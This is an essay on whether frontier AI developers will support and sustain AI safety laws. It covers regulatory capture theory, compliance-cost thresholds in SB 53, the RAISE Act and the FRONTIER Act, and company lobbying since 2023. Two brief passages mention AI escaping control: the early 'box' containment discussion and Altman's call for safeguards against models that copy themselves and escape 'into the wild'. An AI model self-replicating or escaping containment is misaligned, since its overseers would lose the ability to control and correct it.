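# Incumbent support, compliance costs and regulatory capture as reasons AI restrictions might last

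## The claim that large developers will keep AI restrictions in place

Governments have begun to pass laws on how companies may build, release and use artificial intelligence. Some people expect these laws to be weakened over time because compliance costs developers money, and companies lobby against expensive rules. Others argue that if compliance is a greater burden for small competitors than for the largest AI companies, the largest companies have a reason to defend the laws, and their money and lobbying may keep the laws in place. This argument is based on research in economics and political science, most of it older than the AI industry, on why businesses sometimes want the state to regulate them.

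In this dispute, "restrictions" are legally binding limits or duties on building, releasing or using AI systems, which excludes companies' voluntary pledges. But the expectation that restrictions will erode is based largely on what happened to voluntary practices.

### From voluntary practices to laws

One of the oldest proposals in AI safety was to keep a powerful system in a "box", with no connection to the outside world. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT started out in something like one, with no access to the live internet. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, judged in *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* (2023) that for many practical purposes the isolation destroyed most or all of the value of GPT-4, the model behind the chatbot. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plug-ins that let ChatGPT use outside services. *ChatGPT Unleashed* (2023) lists Expedia, OpenTable and Instacart among these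 services. The episode is weaker evidence that AI restrictions erode than it looks, because hardly anyone had asked OpenAI to keep ChatGPT isolated. One reader commented on *GPT-4 Plugs In*, the same post on the forum LessWrong, that nobody had ever said isolation needed to happen, because safety writers had argued that no box would contain a powerful system.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a better example. In 2023 it published a policy that, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, committed it to stop training any model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model was safe. Anthropic dropped this pledge in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in February 2026, citing a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the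 developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been free to revise it. Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July.

If a company known for its concern with safety drops a promise because keeping it is expensive, it seems reasonable to expect that the industry will also press legislators to drop laws that are expensive to follow.

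A company can abandon a pledge and want a law for the same reason. Anthropic complained that its rivals were under no such obligation, and a law would put them under one. The same policy document recommends that third parties govern all relevant developers at the forefront of the field, possibly through national regulation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies with similar voluntary frameworks, which have already fed into California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

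Still, a law that binds every company only removes the disadvantage of going first. The whole industry has to pay to comply, which gives it a motive to lobby for relief. The largest companies are more likely to defend the law over many years if they gain more from it than they lose.

### How a business can gain from a costly rule

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which the state then runs mainly for the industry's benefit. The state can coerce, which even its most powerful citizens cannot. An industry can use that power to obtain cash subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fix prices. The drawback of cash is that newcomers would claim a share of it. Stigler's example was the American quota on oil imports, which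 cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but they would have had to share it with every new refinery. Control over entry avoids this problem by keeping newcomers out. Occupational licensing does so by making it a crime to work without a licence, and the board that regulated American airlines had not let in a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

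On Stigler's account, voters tolerate regulation that benefits an industry because each of them loses too little to study the matter, while the industry gains enough to give a political party votes and money. But politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. When the government allocated oil quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8 percent. This matters for AI because even an industry that gets the regulation it wants may not get a version that favours its biggest members.

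Stigler's claim is also stronger than it needs to be. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's view that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour some firms over others. Established drug manufacturers can afford the expense of proving a new drug safe and effective far better than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

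In 1976 Bruce Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. Yandle recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that people from the affected industries did not always oppose the costly rules and sometimes feared that the reviewers would get rid of them. Yandle explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, like them because they shut down the legal competition for one day a week. Yandle concluded that full-scale deregulation will be rare when both groups "vote together".

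Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) extended this idea to argue that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it. The Baptists supply a public justification and the bootleggers supply money. The Baptists also monitor enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to. But the two groups want the law to say different things. Bootleggers will support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, which limits competition, but not a ban on drinking it, which would lose them customers.

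The think tank R Street applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" model to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers. It expects the established developers to gain pricing power or market share, but it does not say that the resulting rules would last.

Yandle accepted that the coalition could break. New technology, population shifts, changes in input prices or new information about a rule's costs can all make the protected firms lose interest in protection. The 1983 article's best example is AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. Microwave, computer and satellite technology made the markets that regulation closed to the company more attractive than the one it reserved for the company. The Sunday laws are also weak evidence that such rules last. Yandle admitted at the end of the article that, after a century of agitation, saloons still existed and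 were usually open on Sundays.

An established firm can gain from a rule that raises everybody's costs, for reasons that do not depend on politics. Antitrust law had long focused on predatory pricing, where a dominant firm sells at a loss until its competitors go under. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) observed that the dominant firm usually does better by raising its competitors' costs. It does not have to lose money first in the hope of winning it back later. The competitors do not have to leave the market either, because higher costs lead them to produce less, which lets the dominant firm raise its price or take over some of the sales.

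Regulation is one of several ways a dominant firm can raise its rivals' costs. In one example, a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. An industry-wide wage contract can also hurt small, labour-intensive firms more than large, mechanised ones, even though they all sign the same contract. The dominant firm can therefore profit from a measure that raises its own costs, provided the measure raises the price it can charge by more than it raises its average cost.

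### When support amounts to capture

Critics of AI legislation often call this sort of thing regulatory capture. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss think that people use the term far too freely. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the result or process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Anyone who alleges it should meet three demands:

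- give an account of the public interest that others could challenge and show to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry acted on purpose to bring about the shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Showing that large developers have a motive to keep AI restrictions in place, or that they benefit from them, is not enough to show that they will do so. Every regulation redistributes money, so someone always benefits.

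Carpenter and Moss's example of a hasty diagnosis is American regulation of cotton dust in the workplace. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large firms, having paid to comply with the standard, no longer asked the government to change it. He presumed that they valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. He may have been right, but Carpenter and Moss list other explanations for a stable rule that nobody attacks: inertia, the many points at which American institutions can block a change, or broad public support. A firm that has already bought the equipment might also see little to gain from changing the rule. The firms' attitude is consistent with all of these explanations, so it doesn't show which is correct.

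Large AI companies could defend a rule purely out of self-interest without engaging in regulatory capture, if the rule serves the public and they did nothing to distort it. Capture also comes in degrees. In what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, special interests make a regulation less valuable, but the public is still better off with it than without it. They use "corrosive capture" for cases in which firms make rules or enforcement less strict than the legislature intended or the public interest requires. They consider this the more typical complaint of recent decades, which is a reason not to assume that industry influence will keep rules strong.

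### The argument in four links

The reply to people who expect AI restrictions to erode consists of four linked claims. An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, which here mainly means one of the largest AI developers.

1. The rule costs rivals more than it costs incumbents.
2. Incumbents therefore support it.
3. Their support protects it.
4. The protected rule still restrains them.

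Each step in the argument can fail even if the others hold. If one does, incumbents' self-interest is not a reason to expect AI restrictions to last. Public support or inertia may still preserve a law that every company dislikes.

The cost to rivals depends on how legislators draft the rule. Many proposals single out frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and usually identify them by the amount of computing power used in training. A high coverage threshold (the level of computing power, revenue or spending above which a rule applies) exempts small companies, so the rule may cost incumbents more than it costs their small competitors. Licensing, a requirement to hold official permission before acting, could have the opposite effect, depending on who needs the licence. If developers need one, or need one for each model, the state controls entry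 to the market much as Stigler described. If only independent evaluators need one (outside bodies that test a developer's models or audit its safety practices), the state controls who may inspect, and licensing affects small developers mainly through the evaluators' fees. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer may find it close to impossible to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model, while a company that keeps its model on its own servers may find the same duties only expensive.

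A firm with lower compliance costs than its rivals may still oppose a rule, because the rule could leave it poorer than it would be with no rule at all. Firms also back rules for reasons other than a cost advantage. R Street notes that some companies take part in lawmaking because they expect something more costly if they stay out, and their support could fade once that threat does. In a footnote to its recommendation of outside governance, Anthropic asks that smaller developers be spared unnecessary compliance burdens. This suggests that it isn't trying to burden small rivals, although the request would not help its largest competitors.

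A rule is durable if it stays in force without being repealed, delayed, overridden or weakened by amendment. Yandle's list of shocks is a bad sign for the durability of AI restrictions, because AI changes quickly. R Street cites research in which the technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind, so the firms that gain from a rule when it passes may not be the ones with influence a few years later. Incumbents can also weaken regulation while supporting it. For example, a company may sincerely favour a federal statute that preempts stricter state laws, meaning that it overrides and replaces them. Carpenter and Moss describe preemption as a favourite tool of deregulation under President George W. Bush.

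The last link is the easiest to overlook, and it conflicts with the reasoning behind the other three. Incumbents have most to gain from a rule like Salop and Scheffman's product standard, which excludes rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. But such a rule probably requires little that the firm was not already doing, so it could last for decades and leave the most capable AI systems about as dangerous as before. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney described the appeal of weak regulation to a railroad president who was considering seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission created by the act satisfied the popular demand for supervision of the railroads, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the wise course was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter records one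 interested observer's prediction and does not prove that the commission went on to serve the railroads. The letter does show how a regulated company could have good reason to keep a law because it did not constrain the company.

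## When compliance costs shut out smaller developers, and when thresholds spare them

The argument that incumbents will defend AI restrictions starts from the claim that the restrictions cost their rivals more. Whether they do depends on the kind of costs a law creates and which companies must pay them.

Fixed compliance costs are about the same for every company. A developer needs one safety framework, one yearly audit and one team to deal with the regulator, whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Large companies bear these costs more easily because they can spread them over more sales. Variable costs, such as the cost of checking what each customer does with a model, grow with the business, so they favor large companies only if those companies can do the work more cheaply than others.

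### When a costly rule pays

Salop and Scheffman's condition for profiting from a costly rule comes down to simple arithmetic. A firm's profit is the quantity it sells, q, multiplied by the gap between its price and its average cost. Suppose a rule raises the price by Δp and the firm's average cost by ΔAC, while the firm goes on selling the same quantity. Its profit then changes by

q × (Δp − ΔAC)

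The firm gains if the rule raises the price by more than it raises the firm's average cost. It may gain more by changing how much it sells. The price rises only if the rule makes rivals charge more or sell less.

A fixed compliance cost, such as an audit, is an unreliable way to raise rivals' prices. A company normally sets its price according to the cost of serving one more customer, which a fixed cost doesn't change, so rivals that can afford the audit and stay in business have no new reason to charge more. An incumbent therefore gains from a fixed cost mainly when the cost drives some rivals out or discourages new ones from starting. A variable cost makes every sale more expensive for every rival, so it can push up prices even if nobody leaves.

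If a law cost every developer $20 million a year, whatever its size, that would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue and 20 percent for one with $100 million. If the smaller developer had been making a profit of $15 million a year, it would now lose $5 million a year and would probably close or sell itself.

The large developer is not yet better off, because it has also spent $20 million. It could recover the money by raising its prices by 0.2 percent, if it lost no customers, or by picking up the small developer's customers. If it keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar of revenue after the cost of serving them, it needs $40 million in new sales to break even, or two-fifths of the small developer's former sales. If those customers go to another large developer instead, the first one has no new revenue to offset its $20 million. If the law closes ten such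 small companies, the incumbent needs only 4 percent of their combined sales. So a law can take a hundred times larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's and still leave the large one worse off.

Now suppose the law exempts every developer with less than $500 million in revenue. The small developer pays nothing and the large one still pays $20 million, which gives the small developer a slight advantage.

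The exemption also gives growing companies a reason to stay under the threshold. A company with revenue just below $500 million pays nothing, and crossing the threshold costs it $20 million a year. If each extra dollar of revenue brings 50 cents of profit, the company has to reach $540 million before the extra profit covers that cost. A company that expected to level off at $520 million would make more money by stopping at $499 million.

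The burden is heaviest for companies just over the threshold. For them, $20 million is 4 percent of revenue, twenty times the share paid by the developer with $10 billion in revenue. A threshold therefore moves the disadvantage from start-ups to medium-sized companies, which may well be the rivals an incumbent has most reason to fear.

### Who the American laws cover

American legislators have mostly started from the same threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations used to train a model. They differ over what else a company must have or spend before the heavier duties apply.

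| Law or bill | Status | Who is covered | Who has heavier duties | Changing the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million; also those who fine-tune such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million | No separate tier | A state agency could reset the computing figures from 2027; the dollar figures would only follow inflation |
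| SB 53, California | Signed in September 2025 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | A state department makes yearly recommendations to the legislature |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed in December 2025, amended in March 2026 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | A state office may recommend updates |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), federal | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | "Large": over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. "Very large": above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | A federal official may raise them but not lower them |

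The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) had no revenue test. A start-up with no income would have owed the same duties as the richest company in the industry if it trained a covered model, including a yearly outside audit from 2026. The condition that training cost more than $100 million was a late addition. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, explain that it responded to critics who had warned that, as computing became cheaper, a threshold of 10^26 operations would cover far more than the frontier. With the condition, the law would no longer apply to a training run of that size once it cost less than $100 million.

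The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), which succeeded the vetoed bill, has the stated aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It doesn't exempt small frontier developers altogether. A company that has trained a model above the computing line, but has $500 million or less in revenue, must do the following:

- publish a basic report with each new frontier model, giving its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company;
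- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger;
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

It also must not stop employees from reporting catastrophic risks. None of this should cost much. A company that already publishes a "model card" describing each new model can put the required information there. Only large frontier developers have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. The civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation also fall on large frontier developers, according to *SB 53* (2025) by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, which briefs California's senators on bills.

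New York moved closer to California's approach after its legislature passed the RAISE Act. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the act originally applied to models with a computing cost above $100 million. The final version uses California's definitions instead. The negotiators also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the law's effective date as January 1, 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, small frontier developers owe much the same basic report as in California but have only 72 hours to report an incident. The penalties apply to large developers, as in California,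 and those companies also share the cost of running the state office that administers the law.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would regulate small frontier developers as well as large ones. Any company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report with each new model and disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and it could also be subject to emergency orders. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's cosponsors, said in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that it focuses only on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", which is a fair description of its top tier but not of the whole bill.

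A small frontier developer that broke these rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The maximum is the same for everyone, so one day's penalty for a single violation could equal 1 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $100 million, but only 0.01 percent for one that brings in $10 billion. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would also override the corresponding parts of state law, including the California and New York statutes. Federal law would then be harsher on a small frontier developer than the state laws it replaced. This remains hypothetical. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

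The FRONTIER Act would require "large" developers to write and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly compliance audit, register with the Commerce Department and pay fees. "Very large" developers would also have to hire a licensed evaluator. Adding requirements in several small steps distorts companies' decisions less than adding them all at one threshold, since each step adds only part of the cost.

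A company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier, so a laboratory that had raised and spent $20 billion without selling anything would count as a small frontier developer. SB 53 also treats such a laboratory as small, because its only test of size is revenue. SB 1047 would have treated it like any other developer. If a threshold is meant to protect companies that can't afford to comply, classifying this laboratory as small seems like a mistake, because a laboratory with billions to spend on training can afford an audit.

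All three of the later texts count a company's affiliates, so an incumbent can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its model in a small subsidiary. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought courts could deal with AI companies that divide their spending among several legal entities to stay under a threshold, as courts already do in banking and labour law. They also thought the trick would be obvious in an industry with so few companies at the frontier. They worried more about thresholds based on computing power, because how much computing went into a model is open to interpretation. It is unclear, for example, whether the total includes computing used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a training run that failed. A developer could use these ambiguities to keep its models just under the threshold. Regulators might then audit companies' training practices, which would create another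 compliance cost.

### Thresholds that can only go up

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, though only Congress could lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, taking account of inflation, training costs and improvements in hardware and algorithms.

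The Under Secretary can raise the compute threshold but not lower it, which gives smaller companies some protection. As computing gets cheaper, more of them will train models above 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary could raise the threshold to exempt them. An incumbent could not raise the costs of a rival below the threshold by lobbying the Under Secretary to extend the rules to it.

The same power also gives incumbents a reason to lobby for higher thresholds. A company with $6 billion in revenue over three years would drop out of the top tier if the Under Secretary raised the revenue threshold to $7 billion. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest. But a regulator who could only relax the thresholds would mostly hear from companies that wanted them relaxed.

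Raising the thresholds also doesn't help if dangerous models become cheaper to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. The model could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could not extend the law to a company below the computing threshold, even if the company built something that posed a catastrophic risk.

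California left any change to the definitions in SB 53 to its legislature. By January 2027, and every year after, a state department must recommend whether to update them, and it may suggest covering more companies or fewer. SB 53 also acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that this may require more legislation. The European Union's AI Act already sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, whatever the developer's revenue.

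### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Laws on frontier AI are too new to have produced much evidence of how they affect competition. The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018 to companies of nearly every size.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which vendors supplied more than 27,000 leading websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics before and after the law came into force. In the week afterwards, websites' use of vendors fell by 15 percent for EU visitors. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors than the small ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent. Most of the increase came from vendors that handled personal data, and vendors owned by Google and Facebook increased their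 relative share.

This is close to what the argument about incumbents predicts, but a bigger share of a smaller market can still be a loss. With 15 percent less business overall, a vendor had to increase its share by about 18 percent to keep the same amount of business. By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had also returned to roughly their earlier levels, and an advantage that lasts less than a year gives an incumbent little reason to defend a law for a decade. The change did persist among advertising vendors, the group that regulators examined most closely.

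Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. By their estimate the law led about a third of the available apps to leave, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. They argued that the missing new apps mattered most, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will succeed. Because the law reached almost the whole app market at once, its effect is hard to separate from other changes in 2018.

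The app study provides little evidence about the effects of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The GDPR applied even to a two-person company selling an app in Europe, but a company that size selling an AI app in California has no obligations under SB 53 unless it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars according to the office of the bill's author. The study is more relevant to laws that regulate how companies use AI, since these can apply to very large numbers of small firms.

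The vendor study probably applies better to AI, because websites' own choices helped increase concentration. A hospital or bank worried about its own liability may prefer an AI supplier with a published safety framework and a clean audit, even if the law doesn't require either from smaller suppliers. In that case, an exempt small developer would save the cost of compliance but still lose some customers.

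### What compliance costs

Legislators have debated these laws with few figures for what companies would pay. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reported detailed estimates of what SB 53 would cost the state. California's Department of Justice, for instance, expected to need about $2 million a year for eight staff to review incident reports and enforce the law. But the analysis cited only the bill's supporters on companies' costs. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, and its allies wrote that the bill would place no burden on smaller companies, and that its demands on large ones were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

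They had an obvious interest in making the bill sound cheap, but the claim is plausible for the companies they had in mind. SB 53 includes a legislative finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. These companies pay only for what the law requires beyond their existing work, while a newer company that crosses $500 million in revenue without a framework has to pay for all of it. SB 53 could therefore favour incumbents over medium-sized challengers despite its threshold, though the total cost would probably be small for everyone.

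The fees in New York are unlikely to change this. If the state's office cost $2 million a year, as its Californian counterpart does, and five large developers split the bill equally, each would pay $400,000. That is 0.08 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The actual budget and number of companies may differ.

Europe has produced company-level estimates, although they are older and concern a different kind of rule. The AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, to have a quality management system. In a study for the European Commission's impact assessment of the act, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that a new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. Setting it up would take about a fifth to a third of a year's revenue for a company with €1 million in revenue, but a negligible share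 for a frontier developer.

The FRONTIER Act would cost more than SB 53, because it adds audits, registration fees and, for the top ("very large") tier, a licensed evaluator who reports at least every six months. Suppose again that compliance costs $20 million a year. A company at the bottom of the "very large" tier spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so compliance would add 0.6 percent to its spending. A company at the bottom of the "large" tier spends about $333 million, so the same $20 million would add 6 percent. The actual cost would be lower in that tier, because these companies wouldn't need the licensed evaluator.

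For developers funded mostly by investors, spending is a better guide than revenue to whether a rule will shut them out. A "large" developer might earn as little as $17 million a year, less than the $20 million it would pay to comply. But such a company spends a third of a billion dollars a year, and investors, who are clearly covering most of that already, would probably not abandon it over an extra 6 percent.

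### Barriers other than cost

A developer that can afford an audit still can't comply with an audit requirement if no auditor is available. A draft of SB 53 considered by a California State Assembly committee required outside audits, but only from 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The final law dropped the requirement. The FRONTIER Act would require outside audits and tries to allow for a shortage of auditors. Very large developers would not need a licensed evaluator until a year after the government had licensed one with the capacity to take on a client. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would report each year on how many licensed evaluators existed, whether they could meet demand and what kept new ones out.

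Even so, the timetable favours companies that are already large. The bill gives existing developers at least a year to arrange a compliance audit. A company that later grows into the "large" tier, or later has to find a licensed evaluator, would get 90 days. By then the incumbents would have long-standing relationships with the few organisations able to do the work. The independence rules would leave even fewer evaluators to choose from, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work or have worked for the companies that build them.

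Some companies can also influence the regulator more easily than others. Within 180 days of the FRONTIER Act becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing evaluators, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is big enough to trigger further duties. Anyone could comment on the drafts, but a company with a large policy staff could comment on all of them in detail. The bill would also require frameworks to incorporate "widely-accepted" industry practices. The developers with the longest-running frameworks have done most to establish those practices, so a standard based on them would suit those developers. As with Salop and Scheffman's product standard, incumbents would already comply while other companies would have to adapt.

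Most AI companies don't train frontier models. They adapt someone else's model or build a product on top of it, so these laws affect them indirectly, if at all. Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible as a developer once the fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations and cost $10 million. SB 53's coverage depends on how much computing power a company has used, or intends to use, to train a frontier model, which should leave out a start-up that makes minor adjustments to someone else's model.

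Such a start-up might still pay more for the model, but if compliance is mostly a fixed cost, the developer has little reason to pass it on. Even if it did, the increase would be tiny. In the earlier example, $20 million spread over $10 billion of sales came to 0.2 percent. A greater risk to the start-up is a developer that also sells a competing product. That developer could cite its legal duties to justify monitoring customers or imposing restrictive terms on them, and apply these measures more lightly to its own product.

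Laws on the use of AI would affect these companies much more. Ball and Ramakrishnan examined HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and corporate users of AI, apart from small businesses, to write risk management plans and impact assessments for systems that could materially affect a consumer's access to services or jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because the platform's algorithm influences who sees the advertisement. Companies that had never trained a model would have had to answer technical questions that even expert researchers might struggle with. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected that putting this paperwork on a frontier developer's customers would reduce the developer's own sales, by discouraging some of those customers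 from using AI at all.

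## What frontier companies have supported and opposed since 2023

The second step in the argument is that incumbents support AI restrictions because the restrictions hold back their rivals. Since 2023 the largest developers have testified, written to legislators and published essays about most of the important AI bills, so their requests are well documented. Their motives are harder to determine, but three possible motives would lead to different behaviour.

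A company that hopes to profit from exclusion should back expensive rules that reach small developers, and should resist exemptions for them.

A company that is sincerely worried about AI should back rules even when they bind it more than anyone else. It should also be willing to back them early, before any legislature is close to passing something worse.

A company that wants to limit the damage from regulation would prefer to have no rule. It would oppose strict bills while it could still stop them, support mild ones once some law looked likely, and then argue that the mildest law should apply everywhere.

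A large developer may still have a commercial motive for supporting a rule that exempts small companies, because it may worry more about other large developers than about start-ups. If it already tests its models thoroughly, a law requiring everyone to test adds little to its costs but a lot to those of a less careful competitor. So it also matters whether a rule requires more than its supporter already does.

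### The licensing proposals of 2023

On May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee he would create a new federal agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*). He also suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing highly capable models (The Washington Times, 2023), and safeguards to block models that could copy themselves and escape "into the wild" (SecurityWeek).

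A licence to develop models is the kind of control over entry that Stigler described, but Altman wanted the rules to apply only above a threshold. He expected that few companies could afford to train frontier models, and GeekWire quotes him asking for "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors". He also spoke warmly of the start-ups and researchers working below the threshold.

If the cost of training frontier models already kept nearly every company out, a licence would have excluded few more. But those few could have mattered a great deal. For example, Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and soon raised enough money to train frontier models. Under Altman's proposal, xAI would have needed a licence from an agency that OpenAI had helped to design.

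Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, made a similar proposal nine days after the hearing. In a policy blueprint, it recommended licensing both the developers of highly capable models and the data centres that run them. Microsoft makes much of its money by renting out data centres, and it could have met strict security standards more easily than a smaller operator. Of all the proposals large AI companies have made since 2023, this one looks most like an attempt to profit by keeping competitors out.

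OpenAI took a different position in Europe, where the AI Act was still a draft. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as "high-risk" in themselves, which would have subjected them to the act's stricter requirements. About a week after the Senate hearing, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

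A company hoping to exclude small rivals should have welcomed the high-risk label, since every smaller company with a general-purpose model would have faced the same paperwork on a smaller budget. OpenAI's resistance is less clear evidence against sincere concern about catastrophes, since someone with that concern might still think the European categories were a poor fit. But while OpenAI tried to soften the one law that was close to passing, it was asking for a licensing agency that existed only as an idea, and that request placed very little burden on it.

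By May 2025 Altman had stopped asking for licences. He told senators that America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his testimony two years earlier.

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first American bill to seriously test these positions. It did not require a licence, but it would have made developers of the most expensive models test them for catastrophic risks, follow a written safety and security protocol, and undergo yearly outside audits. The state's attorney general could also have asked a court to stop a developer before any harm occurred.

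The state Senate approved the bill 32–1 in May 2024, and the largest companies then tried to stop it. Google said it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta, which lets anyone download its Llama models, argued that developers would stop releasing open models for fear of being held responsible for what other people did with them. In a letter to Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Microsoft, which had proposed licences a year earlier, also sent lawmakers a letter, and The Markup counted the company among the bill's opponents.

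More than 130 start-up founders and the start-up investor Y Combinator also signed a letter against SB 1047. If the bill had protected the largest companies from start-ups, those companies should have supported it while start-ups opposed it. The founders may have misjudged the bill, since its supporters said it would not cover the vast majority of start-ups. Even so, Google and Meta evidently did not see enough advantage in the bill to support it.

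OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 21, 2024, arguing that the federal government should handle national security matters such as chemical and biological weapons, and that a "patchwork" of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill".

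OpenAI's preference for federal rules was at least consistent with Altman's 2023 testimony, in which he proposed a federal agency. But the letter also named the bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. One would have given congressional backing to the government's AI Safety Institute, another would have widened access to research resources, and a third dealt with AI education. As OpenAI described them, none of these bills would have required it to do anything, whereas the state legislation included duties.

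### What Anthropic asked for

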